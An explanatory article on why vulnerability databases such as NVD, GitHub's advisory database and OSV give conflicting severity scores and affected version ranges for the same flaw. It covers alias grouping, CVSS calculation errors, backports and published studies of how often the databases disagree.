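# Conflicting vulnerability records and how AI assistants choose between them

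## How one software flaw comes to have several records

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to read data, change it or stop the program from working. People who run the program need to know how serious the flaw is, which versions contain it and which version to install instead. Several organisations publish this information, each in its own record. The maker of the software issues an advisory. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), founded in 1999, gives the flaw a number and a short base record. Public databases then republish that record with additions. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) lists nine kinds of public source, including national databases in Japan and China. When the records differ, it is often because different people fill in different fields at different times and copy the rest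 from one another.

### The CVE record and the vendor's advisory

Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), the example Mandl and Mandl use, is a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that many Java programs include. The MITRE Corporation maintains the CVE programme, with the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, as sponsors. MITRE assigns some CVE numbers itself and authorises other bodies, the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign the rest. A CNA may be a vendor, an open-source project or a research group, and each covers a defined set of products. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, is the CNA for its own projects, so Apache was responsible for writing the base record for Log4Shell.

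The process starts when someone reports a bug to the CNA, which decides whether the report amounts to one vulnerability, several or none, and then writes a description. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards institute NIST, the description must cover the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. The CNA may also add version numbers, a severity score and links to patches, but many records lack some of these. As safeguards, NIST mentions training for CNA staff and a hierarchy in which some CNAs oversee others, but no step at which an outsider tests the version numbers before publication. A vendor that rejects the finding can have the record tagged as disputed.

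The vendor's security team writes and is responsible for a separate advisory, usually published on the vendor's own site under its own numbering. For Log4Shell, the vendor was also the CNA, but a company that ships Log4j inside its own product may publish another advisory about that product. Mandl and Mandl regard vendor and project advisories as important primary sources because they often contain details that the general databases lack or add only later, such as workarounds and backports. A backport is a fix that the vendor applies to an older release for customers who cannot move to the newest one.

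Backports, which are fixes copied to older release lines, complicate the affected range, the set of versions that a record lists as containing the flaw. In the simple case, the range is continuous and ends just before the fixed version. But if a library's developers fix a flaw in version 3.2 and backport the fix to version 2.9.4, the correct range is everything below 3.2 except 2.9.4 and later 2.9 versions. A record that lists only "below 3.2" marks the repaired 2.9.4 as vulnerable. Linux distributions add to the difficulty because they may repair a package and leave its original version number almost unchanged.

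### What the National Vulnerability Database adds

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which automatically copies each new CVE record, typically within an hour. The copy includes the description, the links and any score from the CNA. NVD analysts, who are contractors, may then "enrich" the record. As NIST describes the work, an analyst reads the linked material, searches the web for more, and adds a weakness category, a severity score if the record has none, and a formal statement of the affected products. A second analyst checks the result before publication. The analysts use only public material, whereas a vendor scoring its own product may know things it has not published.

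The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of ratings into a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 the scorer rates eight properties. Four concern the difficulty of the attack: whether it works over a network (AV), whether it needs special conditions (AC), whether the attacker needs an account (PR) and whether a user has to do something first (UI). Three concern the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The eighth, scope, covers whether the damage can reach beyond the flawed component's own security boundary. The list of ratings is the vector, and a fixed formula converts it into the base score. For a flaw with some impact and no change of scope, the formula is:

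- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

Each abbreviation stands for a weight that the standard attaches to the rating. A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone can exploit it over a network, with no special conditions, no account and no help from a user, and the victim loses all confidentiality, integrity and availability. That score combines 5.87 for impact and 3.89 for exploitability. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and anything lower but above zero low. If a second scorer decides that a user must first open a file, the weight for user interaction drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8, so a disagreement about one property out of eight changes the flaw's severity from critical to high.

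NVD identifies affected products with a naming scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). A CPE name is a string of colon-separated fields for the kind of product, the vendor, the product, the version and some further details. The name for version 2.14.1 of Log4j begins `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1`, where the "a" means application. The analyst combines these names, with version limits where needed, into an applicability statement, which security tools match against an inventory of installed software. The scheme was designed around products with vendors, so it fits a commercial firewall better than a library that programmers download in pieces.

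### GitHub's advisories and OSV

Programmers mostly get open-source code as packages from a registry. A record with a package-based range gives the registry's ecosystem, the exact package name and the affected versions, ordered by the ecosystem's own rules. In Maven, the main ecosystem for Java, the relevant part of Log4j is the package `org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core`. A tool can compare that name directly with a program's list of dependencies. Mandl and Mandl point out that no consistently unambiguous mapping exists between package names and CPE names, so someone who converts a range from one kind of record to the other has to make decisions and can get them wrong.

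The GitHub Advisory Database lists affected software by package. GitHub, the code-hosting company, names nine sources for its reviewed advisories, including NVD, several databases that each cover one programming language, and its own users. A project's maintainers can privately draft an advisory and prepare the fix on GitHub, then publish both. GitHub's curators then review the text and add it to the database. GitHub is also a CNA, so it can issue the CVE number for a maintainer's advisory, and NVD then copies the resulting record. Anyone may propose a correction to a published advisory, including its severity or list of packages, and the curators accept or reject it.

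Curators check a reviewed advisory for validity, make sure it has a full description, and link it to packages in one of twelve supported ecosystems. An unreviewed advisory enters the database automatically from the NVD feed, and GitHub does not check it for validity or completeness. Both kinds get an identifier beginning with GHSA, but Dependabot, GitHub's alerting service, warns projects only about reviewed advisories.

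GitHub has not reviewed most of the advisories in its database. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, collected all 288,604 advisories that GitHub's interface returned on 21 August 2025, covering 2019 to 2025. GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of them, or 8.2%. The share is low partly because many CVE records concern operating systems, devices and commercial programs that no supported registry carries, and GitHub does not plan to review those. A GHSA identifier alone does not show that a record has had a second check.

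Segal and colleagues traced 67.2% of the reviewed advisories to NVD and 26.4% to advisories that maintainers had written on GitHub. Most of the rest came from language-specific databases. The study also found a regular sequence in which a maintainer publishes an advisory on GitHub, NVD publishes the flaw next, and the GitHub Advisory Database follows. Some text therefore passes from GitHub to NVD and back, so a value that appears in all three places may rest on one person's judgement.

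The origin of an advisory also affects how long the check takes. For advisories published after June 2022, when GitHub finished importing older NVD records, Segal and colleagues found that GitHub reviewed 95.4% of the maintainers' advisories within five days, against 78.2% of those linked to NVD. Measured from the release of the fix, the median wait was about 2 days for the maintainers' advisories and 28 days for the NVD ones. (These delays cover only advisories that GitHub did eventually review.)

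The queue grew much longer in the spring of 2026. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times the usual monthly number, but GitHub says this was not enough. Private vulnerability reports rose from a few hundred a week in January to more than 3,000 in most weeks of May, according to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026). From mid-April, review times stretched to about a week, and then to several weeks for a meaningful share of reports. A curator can review a well-prepared report in a few minutes. Reviews take longer when the curator has to reconstruct the version range from the code's history, or when the CVE record, the maintainer's note and the code disagree about what the flaw affects. GitHub has given curators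 AI tools for the research, but people still make every decision. By GitHub's own assessment, quality has held.

By 23 September 2026 there were 35,774 reviewed advisories, about 50% more than thirteen months earlier. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counts 10,492 from 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. The 8.2% figure is for August 2025, and the share may well have changed since then.

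A record reaches OSV (Open Source Vulnerability) last. The name covers both a file format and a database, OSV.dev, which gathers records in that format from many sources. An OSV record has its own identifier, a list of aliases such as the CVE number, and affected version ranges listed by package. GitHub publishes its advisories as OSV files, so OSV.dev can import them without conversion. The judgement in these records is still that of GitHub or the source GitHub copied, and a correction normally has to start there. If OSV.dev and GitHub give the same fixed version, both entries usually come from a single finding.

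### NIST's retreat from full coverage

NVD used to try to enrich every CVE record, but it fell behind in February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) puts the backlog at about 13,000 vulnerabilities at the start of June 2024 and more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, although NIST had promised to clear it by September 2024. The inspectors blame the lack of a strategic plan and slow decisions. NIST's lawyers called the draft report incomplete and its wording unfair, but the agency accepted all six recommendations. The growth in submissions to the CVE programme, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, also contributed to the backlog.

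Under the change that NIST (2026) announced on 15 April, NVD still lists every CVE record but gives priority for enrichment to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, with a target of one business day;
- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software" as Executive Order 14028 defines it, which includes programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data.

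NIST labels everything else "Lowest Priority", and users can request an exception by email. It also moved the backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA had already supplied one. Analysts may still rescore a flaw on request, or if they notice that the CNA's score does not fit the public facts.

The announcement presents the second score as standard practice until that day, but the Office of Inspector General reports that NIST had informally adopted a "gap-filling" approach in June 2025, under which it would score only flaws that nobody else had scored. NIST never wrote this into policy, and in December 2025 the inspectors still found analysts scoring flaws that already had a score. CISA had started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. The two agencies used the same contractor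 but did not coordinate. The inspectors counted at least 21,000 instances up to December 2025 in which both had done the same task for the same flaw, costing NIST roughly $200,000.

The inspectors fairly questioned whether the second score was worth having, but their case against it is only partly convincing. By August 2025, nearly 80% of CVE programme participants included severity scores in their submissions. NIST officials argued that submitters may be biased and that an independent score guards against this, but they gave the inspectors no evidence of bias. NIST's lawyers added that the law obliges the agency to assign severity metrics to flaws in open-source software. The inspectors replied that the law does not name CVSS or require NIST to calculate a score.

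In a small test, they also had three of their own specialists score a random sample of flaws, with two specialists scoring each flaw. The two produced the same vector for 8 of the 69 flaws they managed to analyse (12%). This supports the view that scores depend on who does the scoring, but it is weak evidence about NVD's analysts, who according to NIST train for several months and have every score double-checked. The test was also strict, because two vectors that differ in one rating can still give scores in the same band.

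After the change, newer flaws should less often have two official scores, and the one score will more often be the vendor's own. Many will have no CPE names, because CISA stopped writing them in December 2024 and left NVD as the only federal source. GitHub's unreviewed advisories come straight from the NVD feed, so they will tend to lack whatever NVD leaves blank. NIST's announcement does not withdraw the second scores already published, and readers can still find them for older flaws.

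NIST now hopes that automation will restore some of the work it has given up. In August 2026 it published a request for comments on modernising NVD, open until 13 October. TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* reports that NIST asked which parts of the work AI could take over and which should stay under human review. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) adds that NIST also asked whether the present identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough. NIST is already developing an AI tool for enrichment called V-etalon, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a webinar for 17 September on an AI agent workflow for NVD, with early results from its use there. If that work succeeds, other language models will read NVD fields that were partly drafted by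 a language model.

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that answers using documents a search has found. When a user asks whether a given version of Log4j is safe, the search is likely to return one or more of the records described here, because they are public, contain the flaw's number and the product's name, and state the affected versions more directly than most other pages.

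## What counts as a conflict between two records

Two records conflict when they give incompatible values for the same field, for the same flaw in the same software. Values for different fields, flaws or software can differ without conflicting. If one record leaves the field empty, or the two values use different scales, the difference is a gap. A gap leaves the reader with less information, but it doesn't require choosing between two answers, as a conflict does.

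RogoLabs' *Methodology*, the rules of a project that compares NVD's severity scores with GitHub's, defines a conflict in much the same way. It counts two scores as a conflict only if both use the same version of CVSS and the numbers differ. It classes missing scores and scores on different versions as gaps. Flaws that NVD has rejected but that still have a GitHub advisory go in a separate class, since the dispute there is over whether the flaw exists.

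### The same flaw

Each database numbers its own entries, so comparing records starts with working out which identifiers refer to the same flaw. OSV records have an "aliases" field for this. Under the rules in Chang and Cox (2026), *Open Source Vulnerability format*, two identifiers are aliases if any given piece of software has either both vulnerabilities or neither, and if one patch fixes both and nothing else. Aliasing works in both directions, and if A is an alias of B and B is an alias of C, then A is an alias of C.

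The format has two other links, "related" and "upstream", for looser connections. "Related" covers cases such as a similar but separate flaw. It works in both directions, but two flaws related to the same third flaw may have nothing to do with each other. "Upstream" runs one way, typically from a Linux distribution's advisory to the CVE records for the flaws it addresses. One advisory may cover several flaws, so the rules forbid the distribution from listing those records as aliases.

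Because aliases carry over, a program can build groups by following them. It starts with one identifier, adds every alias in that record, opens the records of those aliases, and continues until nothing new appears. In *Reconciling 15 OSS Vulnerability Databases*, benzsevern did this with public data from April 2026. The databases' own records had 616,237 distinct identifiers, which fell into 608,463 groups, and 345,568 of the groups contained at least two identifiers. That last figure probably overstates the overlap. About 297,000 of the records were GitHub's unreviewed copies from NVD, and benzsevern did not download NVD itself, so many of the groups must consist of one GitHub record and the CVE number it cites.

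The method treats every alias as correct, but some are wrong. In *Got Alias?*, nscuro describes a GitHub advisory that names one CVE number, CVE-2021-43299, while four other CVE records link back to the same advisory. Those four concern different bugs in the same calling software: two stack overflows, a read outside the bounds of a buffer and a buffer overflow. OSV listed all five numbers as aliases of the advisory. A program that follows these aliases will put the five flaws in one group, and may then report a conflict between the severity scores of two unrelated bugs. In another of nscuro's cases, an entry in the Go language's vulnerability database, GO-2022-0586, covered four flaws and listed all their identifiers as aliases.

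Mistaking two flaws for one can do more than distort statistics. It can lead people to believe that a vendor who fixed the first flaw has also fixed the second, as an old post on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, pointed out.

A missing alias has the opposite effect. The program treats two records of one flaw as two flaws and never compares them, so any conflict goes uncounted. The maintainers of the Go database found quite a few missing aliases when they checked against OSV.dev, according to Go's *data/reports*, a note on the resulting changes. Many came from GitHub advisories that a project had published on its own page but that had not reached GitHub's global database. The maintainers also decided that some identifiers OSV.dev treated as aliases were only related.

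Wrong aliases can cause others to go missing. In the discussion under OSV's *Always return the upstream aliases when no alias groups are generated*, a participant traces one missing alias group to CVE-2024-6104. Many advisories from Chainguard, which distributes software packages, referred to that CVE, and the chain of aliases grew so long that OSV.dev's program skipped the group.

One remedy is to store the origin of each link. Dependency-Track, a program that organisations use to monitor the components in their software, adopted this design in February 2026. It records who claimed that two identifiers are aliases and derives the groups from those claims (nscuro, 2026, *ADR-014*). If GitHub withdraws a mistaken link, the program can delete that claim and rebuild the group without changing claims from NVD or other sources. This makes errors easier to correct, but someone still has to notice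 them.

Aliases also depend on an earlier decision about how many flaws there are. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions*, an archived set of rules, told analysts to assign separate CVE numbers to different types of bug, and warned that other databases would split and merge reports differently. Snyk, a commercial database, had 12 entries for one flaw, CVE-2021-21290, when nscuro looked, apparently one for each affected module. In *VDB Woes* (jericho, 2026), a veteran of several vulnerability databases recalls arguments that took up half the team for days or weeks over whether one disclosure was a single vulnerability.

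### The same field

Fields with the same name can hold different kinds of data. The severity field in an OSV record may contain a CVSS vector from version 2, 3 or 4, or a priority that Ubuntu assigns to flaws in its Linux distribution. Ubuntu bases its priority partly on how many users a flaw is likely to affect and whether attackers are already using it. A CVSS base score includes neither factor, so Ubuntu can rate a flaw "medium" and NVD can score it 9.8 without disagreeing about any of the facts.

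The same caution applies to scores from different CVSS versions, which rate different sets of properties and combine them differently. Sonatype's *Why does CVE-2025-55182 have CVSS 9.3 and Not 10* answers a customer question about a flaw in React, a library for building web pages. The 9.3 is a version 4 score, which Sonatype, a security company, attributes to its researchers' analysis and to a fixed order of preference among sources and versions. A 10 on version 3.1 is on a different scale, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

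These gaps are common enough to hide the real conflicts if a study counts them together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Boles, Izurieta and Reinhold used data from March 2025 to link records from NVD, GitHub and OSV through their aliases. In 214,696 pairs, both records had a version 3.1 vector. In another 99,882, only one did. The study compared only the pairs with two vectors, which seems right because the others have no second version 3.1 vector to compare.

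Boles and colleagues also compared vectors, which catches disagreements that the final scores hide. For example, two scorers might assess a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network without an account or a user's help. If one thinks it exposes all confidential data but does no other harm, and the other thinks it only makes the program completely unavailable, both arrive at 7.5, because the standard weights the two kinds of loss equally.

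NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) compares GitHub's ratings with NIST's and shows a real conflict of judgement over CVE-2024-28247. The two organisations agreed on six of the eight properties but differed on availability and on integrity, where GitHub saw a low impact and NIST saw none. This is a conflict because both were rating the same properties of the same flaw, so at most one of them can be right.

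### One vector with two scores

Comparing vectors rather than scores also keeps arithmetic errors from being counted as conflicts. *Miscalculation of CVSS 3.1 score vs. NVD/FIRST CVSS calculator*, a public issue that srmish-jfrog addressed to GitHub, reports that GitHub's interface returned a score of 9.7 for CVE-2025-55754. The calculators run by NVD and by FIRST, the body that maintains CVSS, gave 9.6 for the same vector. That vector describes an attack that requires no account or special conditions but does require a user to take some action. The impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high and can spread beyond the flawed component.

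Because the damage can spread, the calculation needs the changed-scope formula in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, which differs from the simpler one for contained damage. With the standard's weights, it runs as follows:

- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835
- Base score = 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.835) = 9.594, rounded up to 9.6

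So the reported 9.7 is wrong, and rounding the result differently would not produce it. It more likely came from the formula for the CVSS environmental score, which an organisation can use to adjust the rating to its own systems. The impact part of that formula ends with a slightly different term, 3.25 × (0.9148 × 0.9731 − 0.02)¹³. With no adjustments, the environmental formula gives 9.680 for this vector, which rounds up to 9.7.

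A second bug fits the same explanation. A contributor to a Ruby CVSS library, taladrane, found that the library returned 10.0 for a similar vector whose correct score is 9.9, and blamed a missing rounding step. But the base formula gives 9.890 for that vector, which no ordinary rounding turns into 10.0. The environmental formula gives 9.977, which does round to 10.0. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and either program may have had another fault.

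Errors like these are small but not rare. RogoLabs reports that about 8% of the conflicts in its data are differences of exactly 0.1, and warns that gaps of 0.2 or 0.3 may also come from the software. Even a difference of 0.1 can move a flaw from high to critical. OSV records avoid part of the problem because their CVSS entries store the vector, not the score, but anyone who needs the score must then calculate it correctly.

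### The same software

A package name identifies software only together with its ecosystem. Chang and Cox give the example of zlib, which names one package in npm, the JavaScript registry, and a different one in PyPI, the Python registry. A program that matches records by name alone will compare the versions of two unrelated libraries. Sorting records by folder is not safe either, since benzsevern found a record in OSV's PyPI download whose only affected package was a Java library.

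One flaw may also affect several packages, each with its own version numbers. In benzsevern's data, the group for Log4Shell covered Log4j's core Java package and four others derived from it. Two records can therefore list different fixed versions and both be right, if one version applies to the core package and the other to a derivative. The same can happen with a single product whose macOS and Windows editions have different affected versions.

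Backports by Linux distributions cause the most confusing cases. Suppose a library's developers fix a flaw in version 2.4.9, and a distribution backports the fix to its 2.4.8 package as 2.4.8-3. The developers' advisory correctly lists 2.4.8 as vulnerable, and the distribution's advisory correctly lists 2.4.8-3 as fixed. Someone who drops the suffix sees 2.4.8 listed as both vulnerable and fixed, but the two advisories describe different code.

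*Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025) cites this practice as the reason that the fix for one CVE can differ considerably between distributions. Before OSV added the upstream link in late 2024, a scan of a Linux system could turn up the original CVE record, the distribution's tracking entry and its patch notice without clearly stating how they were connected. OSV's own scanner now shows the notice furthest down the chain and groups the upstream CVE records under it. That notice covers the software that users of the distribution's package are running.

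Someone has to enforce the rule against using aliases for upstream flaws. In December 2025, mswilson (2025) quoted that rule when proposing a correction that would list React's CVE-2025-55182 as a related identifier.

### Comparing two version ranges

Once two records pass these tests, their severity vectors are easy to compare, but their version ranges need some work first because people write the same range in different ways. VulDB's *Version Handling* explains that this commercial database always gives the last affected version in its data fields, while many others give the first fixed version. "Up to and including 2.4.8" and "below 2.4.9" cover the same releases if nothing came out between those two versions.

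Two version ranges can be compared by expanding each into a list of the versions the developers released and counting the versions that appear in only one list. If the count is zero, the ranges agree. Otherwise, they disagree about the leftover versions, and the choice of record changes the answer for a user running one of them. Both expansions must use the same release list and the ecosystem's own version ordering, in which 2.10 normally comes after 2.9.

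*Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2023) describes a range in an OSV record as a series of events. An "introduced" event gives the first version with the flaw, with 0 standing for the beginning. A "fixed" event gives the first version without it. A "last_affected" event gives the last version known to have it. To test a version, a program starts with the answer "safe" and goes through the events in order. It changes the answer to "vulnerable" if the version is at or after an introduced event, and back to "safe" if the version is at or after a fixed event or later than a last_affected event.

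This scheme can represent a backport. The earlier flaw, repaired in both 2.9.4 and 3.2, is listed as introduced at 0, fixed at 2.9.4, introduced at 3.0 and fixed at 3.2. Under these events, version 2.9.5 is safe and version 3.1 is vulnerable.

A single range can contain fixed or last_affected events but not both, and the format's specification recommends fixed wherever possible. The choice affects what counts as a conflict. A record with last_affected at 2.4.8 covers the same releases as one with fixed at 2.4.9, but it doesn't identify the version that contains the repair. The two records therefore agree on the affected range but have a gap on the fixed version.

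Converting a record from one format to another can create an unintended conflict. GitHub listed a flaw in Guava, a Java library, as affecting versions up to and including 29.0. *Support limit and last_affected range events* (nscuro, July 2022) points out that the OSV version of the record had an introduced event at 0 but no end to the affected range. The 29.0 limit appeared only in a separate field that programs are supposed to ignore when they test a version. A scanner that followed the rules would have flagged every later release of Guava, although GitHub had not listed those releases as affected.

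### An invented example with four records

In this invented example, a library has released versions 1.8.0, 1.9.0, 2.0.0, 2.1.0, 2.2.0, 2.3.0, 2.4.0, 2.4.7, 2.4.8 and 2.4.9. Four records describe the same flaw in it, and all have correct aliases and the same package name. The vendor, an NVD analyst and a GitHub curator each worked out the range of affected versions separately, and OSV imported GitHub's range.

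| Record | Affected range | Fixed version | Is 1.9.0 affected? | Is 2.4.8 affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.4.9 | 2.4.9 | No | Yes |
| NVD | everything before 2.4.9 | 2.4.9 | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub | 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.4.7 | 2.4.7 | No | No |
| OSV | 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.4.7 | 2.4.7 | No | No |

When the ranges are expanded into lists, the vendor's contains seven releases, NVD's nine and GitHub's five. NVD includes 1.8.0 and 1.9.0, which the vendor leaves out. GitHub leaves out 2.4.7 and 2.4.8, which the vendor includes. NVD and GitHub differ on all four. These are true conflicts, and some of the errors they can lead to are more serious than others. If NVD is wrong to include 1.9.0, people using that release will upgrade unnecessarily, which is less serious than people staying on 2.4.8 and believing they are safe because GitHub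 wrongly left it out.

OSV's range is copied from GitHub's, so the four records represent only three independent opinions. Two of those three mark 2.4.8 as affected, although counting all four records gives a tie. For 1.9.0, the count against "affected" is two to one rather than three to one. Neither majority proves anything about the code, but including OSV in the count means counting the GitHub curator's judgement twice.

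Whether sources are independent has to be judged separately for each value. If the NVD analyst had copied 2.4.9 from the vendor's advisory and decided only the start of the range, the vendor would be the only independent source for 2.4.9, and opinions on 2.4.8 would be split one to one. The same applies to severity scores. RogoLabs found that in about 7% of its conflicts, the score under NVD's name was the CNA's, which NVD had passed along without analysing the flaw. GitHub's score may also have come from the project's maintainers or the CNA.

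A copy can also differ temporarily from its original. If GitHub changed its fixed version to 2.4.9, OSV would show 2.4.7 until the next import, and a program comparing the two before then would report a conflict when there was only a delay. OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets a target of keeping data no more than 15 minutes old 99.5% of the time. Deletions can take longer to appear. When a source that OSV reads from a code repository deletes a record, OSV's copy remains and still counts as valid.

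## How often the databases disagree about severity

Published rates of disagreement about severity range from under 1% to well over half. Much of the spread comes from which records each study counts. The rate is low when a study includes copied records, because a copy normally has the same score as its original, and high when it includes only flaws that two organisations scored separately.

### One pair in eight, or more than half

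Boles and colleagues linked March 2025 records from NVD, GitHub and OSV. Of the 214,696 pairs with two CVSS version 3.1 vectors, 27,408 (12.76%) had different vectors. The rate was 5.62% for version 4 (392 of 6,971 pairs) and about 0.4% for version 3.0 (65 of 16,729). The study also found that each of the ten flaws attackers exploited most in 2023, according to CISA, had the same version 3.1 severity in every database that listed it.

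RogoLabs' *The Consensus Engine*, a public tracker run by J. Gamblin, reports very different results. It compares NVD and GitHub scores every six hours. When both have scored a flaw, their scores differ more often than they agree, and RogoLabs describes the problem as growing. Only about 4.5% of the CVE records in the dataset have both scores, and RogoLabs warns against applying the disagreement rate to CVE records in general. Most of the flaws in that group are in packages that programmers download, and few are in firmware or network appliances.

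The two projects appear to use different parts of GitHub's database. Boles and colleagues had 268,644 GitHub records, nearly as many as the 276,339 from NVD, so their data must include the unreviewed advisories that GitHub imports from the NVD feed. The RogoLabs dataset probably leaves out most of these imports, since only 4.5% of its flaws have two scores. An imported score is copied from NVD, so the two agree unless one side later changes its score. Neither project gives this explanation for the contrast, which is an inference from the size of the datasets and the way GitHub fills its database.

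A rough calculation shows that the explanation is at least plausible. Suppose that copies always agree and that separately written vectors differ 56% of the time, a rate that an older count found for scores from NIST and vendors. About 23% of the pairs would then have to be independent to produce the overall rate of 12.76%. If separately written vectors differed 87.5% of the time, as in one sample of GitHub's flaws that NVD checked, the share would be about 15%. Both shares are above the 8.2% of advisories that GitHub had reviewed by August 2025, but they needn't match it exactly, because a reviewed advisory also has a copy in OSV and so appears in more pairs.

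Copying can also raise the disagreement rate, because Boles and colleagues counted pairs of records rather than flaws. If NVD and GitHub disagree about a flaw and OSV has copied GitHub, two of the flaw's three pairs differ. Boles and colleagues also don't explain which vector they used when an NVD entry contained both NIST's and the vendor's.

The matching scores for the ten most exploited flaws may not reflect independent judgments. OSV, which imports GitHub's reviewed advisories, listed only one of the ten, Log4Shell. The absence of the other nine suggests that GitHub's entries for them were unreviewed imports from NVD. If so, their scores match because GitHub copied them, and the match isn't evidence that two analysts would agree on a famous flaw.

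The lower rate for version 4 may have a similar cause. If few organisations besides the CNA wrote their own version 4 vectors in early 2025, most pairs would contain the CNA's vector twice. Boles and colleagues don't test this explanation. Version 4 may also be easier to apply consistently.

### The Japanese and Chinese databases

*A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the copying explanation. It uses records up to January 2024 to compare NVD with one national database that mostly copies NVD and another that seems to score flaws itself.

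Japan's database, JVNDB, imports CVE entries from NVD every business day. The two databases shared 221,274 entries and had different version 2 vectors for 5,123 of them. After checking NVD's change history, Lin and colleagues attributed 3,020 of these differences to real adjustments and the rest to outdated values. For version 3.0, they found 6,744 different vectors, nearly all of them real adjustments. These differences affect about 3% of the shared entries, but the rate among entries with a version 3.0 vector must be somewhat higher, since some entries lack one. In another 4,536 entries, JVNDB had NVD's version 3.1 vector labeled as version 3.0, which is strong evidence of copying.

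China's CNVD uses only version 2 of CVSS, so Lin and colleagues compared its scores with NVD's version 2 scores. CNVD's score was higher for 55,427 of the 87,423 shared entries, or 63.4%, by 1.5 to 2 points on average. The total rate of disagreement is at least that high, because the figure leaves out any entries that CNVD scored lower. CNVD often rated an attack as less complex than NVD did, or as requiring no login. It also rated the impact on confidentiality or integrity higher in at least 16,436 entries.

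Lin and colleagues conclude that CNVD scores flaws independently, but they can't tell whether its higher scores come from closer technical study or from an unwritten editorial policy. CNVD's scores differ from NVD's in most cases, compared with a few per cent for the database that mostly copies NVD. The two comparisons aren't a controlled experiment, because they use different sets of flaws and partly different CVSS versions, but the gap between them is large and in the expected direction.

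### NVD's audit of GitHub's scores

NVD regularly checks the ratings that CNAs submit against those of its own analysts. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 09/05/2025* (2025) covers 40 flaws for which GitHub was the CNA. Each flaw has eight ratings, and 245 of the 320 ratings (76.6%) match NVD's.

NVD uses the rate to grade CNAs as "Reference" (below 70%), "Contributor" (70% to 94.9%) or "Provider" (95% or above). GitHub's rate of 76.6% makes it a "Contributor".

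Single ratings match much more often than whole vectors, because one mismatch is enough to make two vectors different. In this sample, all eight ratings match for only 5 of the 40 flaws, so the vectors differ for the other 35, or 87.5%. The 75 mismatches could have fallen on as few as 10 flaws or been spread over all 40. If each rating had an independent 76.6% chance of matching, all eight would match for about 12% of flaws, or about 5 of 40. Even a CNA in the top grade, with 95% of its ratings matching, could differ from NVD on as many as 16 of 40 flaws.

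The two rates can move in opposite directions. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), 262 of 320 ratings match (81.9%), a clearly higher share than in September, but only 3 of the 40 flaws match on all eight ratings, down from 5. Most of the flaws in the later sample differ in a single rating, so the mismatches are spread more thinly.

The samples are small, and the rate rose from 70.6% in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/02/2025* (2025) to 74.4% a week later in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/09/2025* (2025). NVD doesn't explain in these audits how it chooses the flaws, so it isn't safe to apply their rates to all of GitHub's scores.

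#### Severity bands and direction

The audits list ratings and not base scores, but the scores follow from the vectors. For the 40 flaws in the September 2025 audit, the formulas give these results:

- The base scores differ for 34 flaws. NVD's is higher for 25 of them and GitHub's for 9.
- The two scores fall in different severity bands for 22 flaws, or 55%.
- For CVE-2025-46821, the vectors differ in two ratings but both give 5.3.

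The widest gap is for CVE-2024-51736. GitHub rates its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, which makes the base score 0, while NVD rates all three as high, for a score of 9.8. A score of 0 for a published vulnerability looks more like a data-entry mistake than a considered judgement, though the audit doesn't establish which it was. Excluding this vulnerability would hardly change the totals.

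RogoLabs' *How They Disagree* also finds that the differences follow patterns in particular CVSS properties, and that the organisation tending to give the higher score has changed over time. The result from one sample, where NVD gave the higher score more often by 25 to 9, therefore doesn't justify a permanent correction to its scores.

The reasons NVD gives partly explain why its scores were usually higher in September 2025. When the public material listed nothing that limited the damage to availability, for instance, NVD's analysts often rated the impact as high and noted the lack of listed limits. When the material didn't say that a user had to do something, they rated user interaction as "none", which raises the score. A maintainer may have known about a limit but not written it down, so NVD and GitHub may disagree even if they apply the CVSS rules in the same way.

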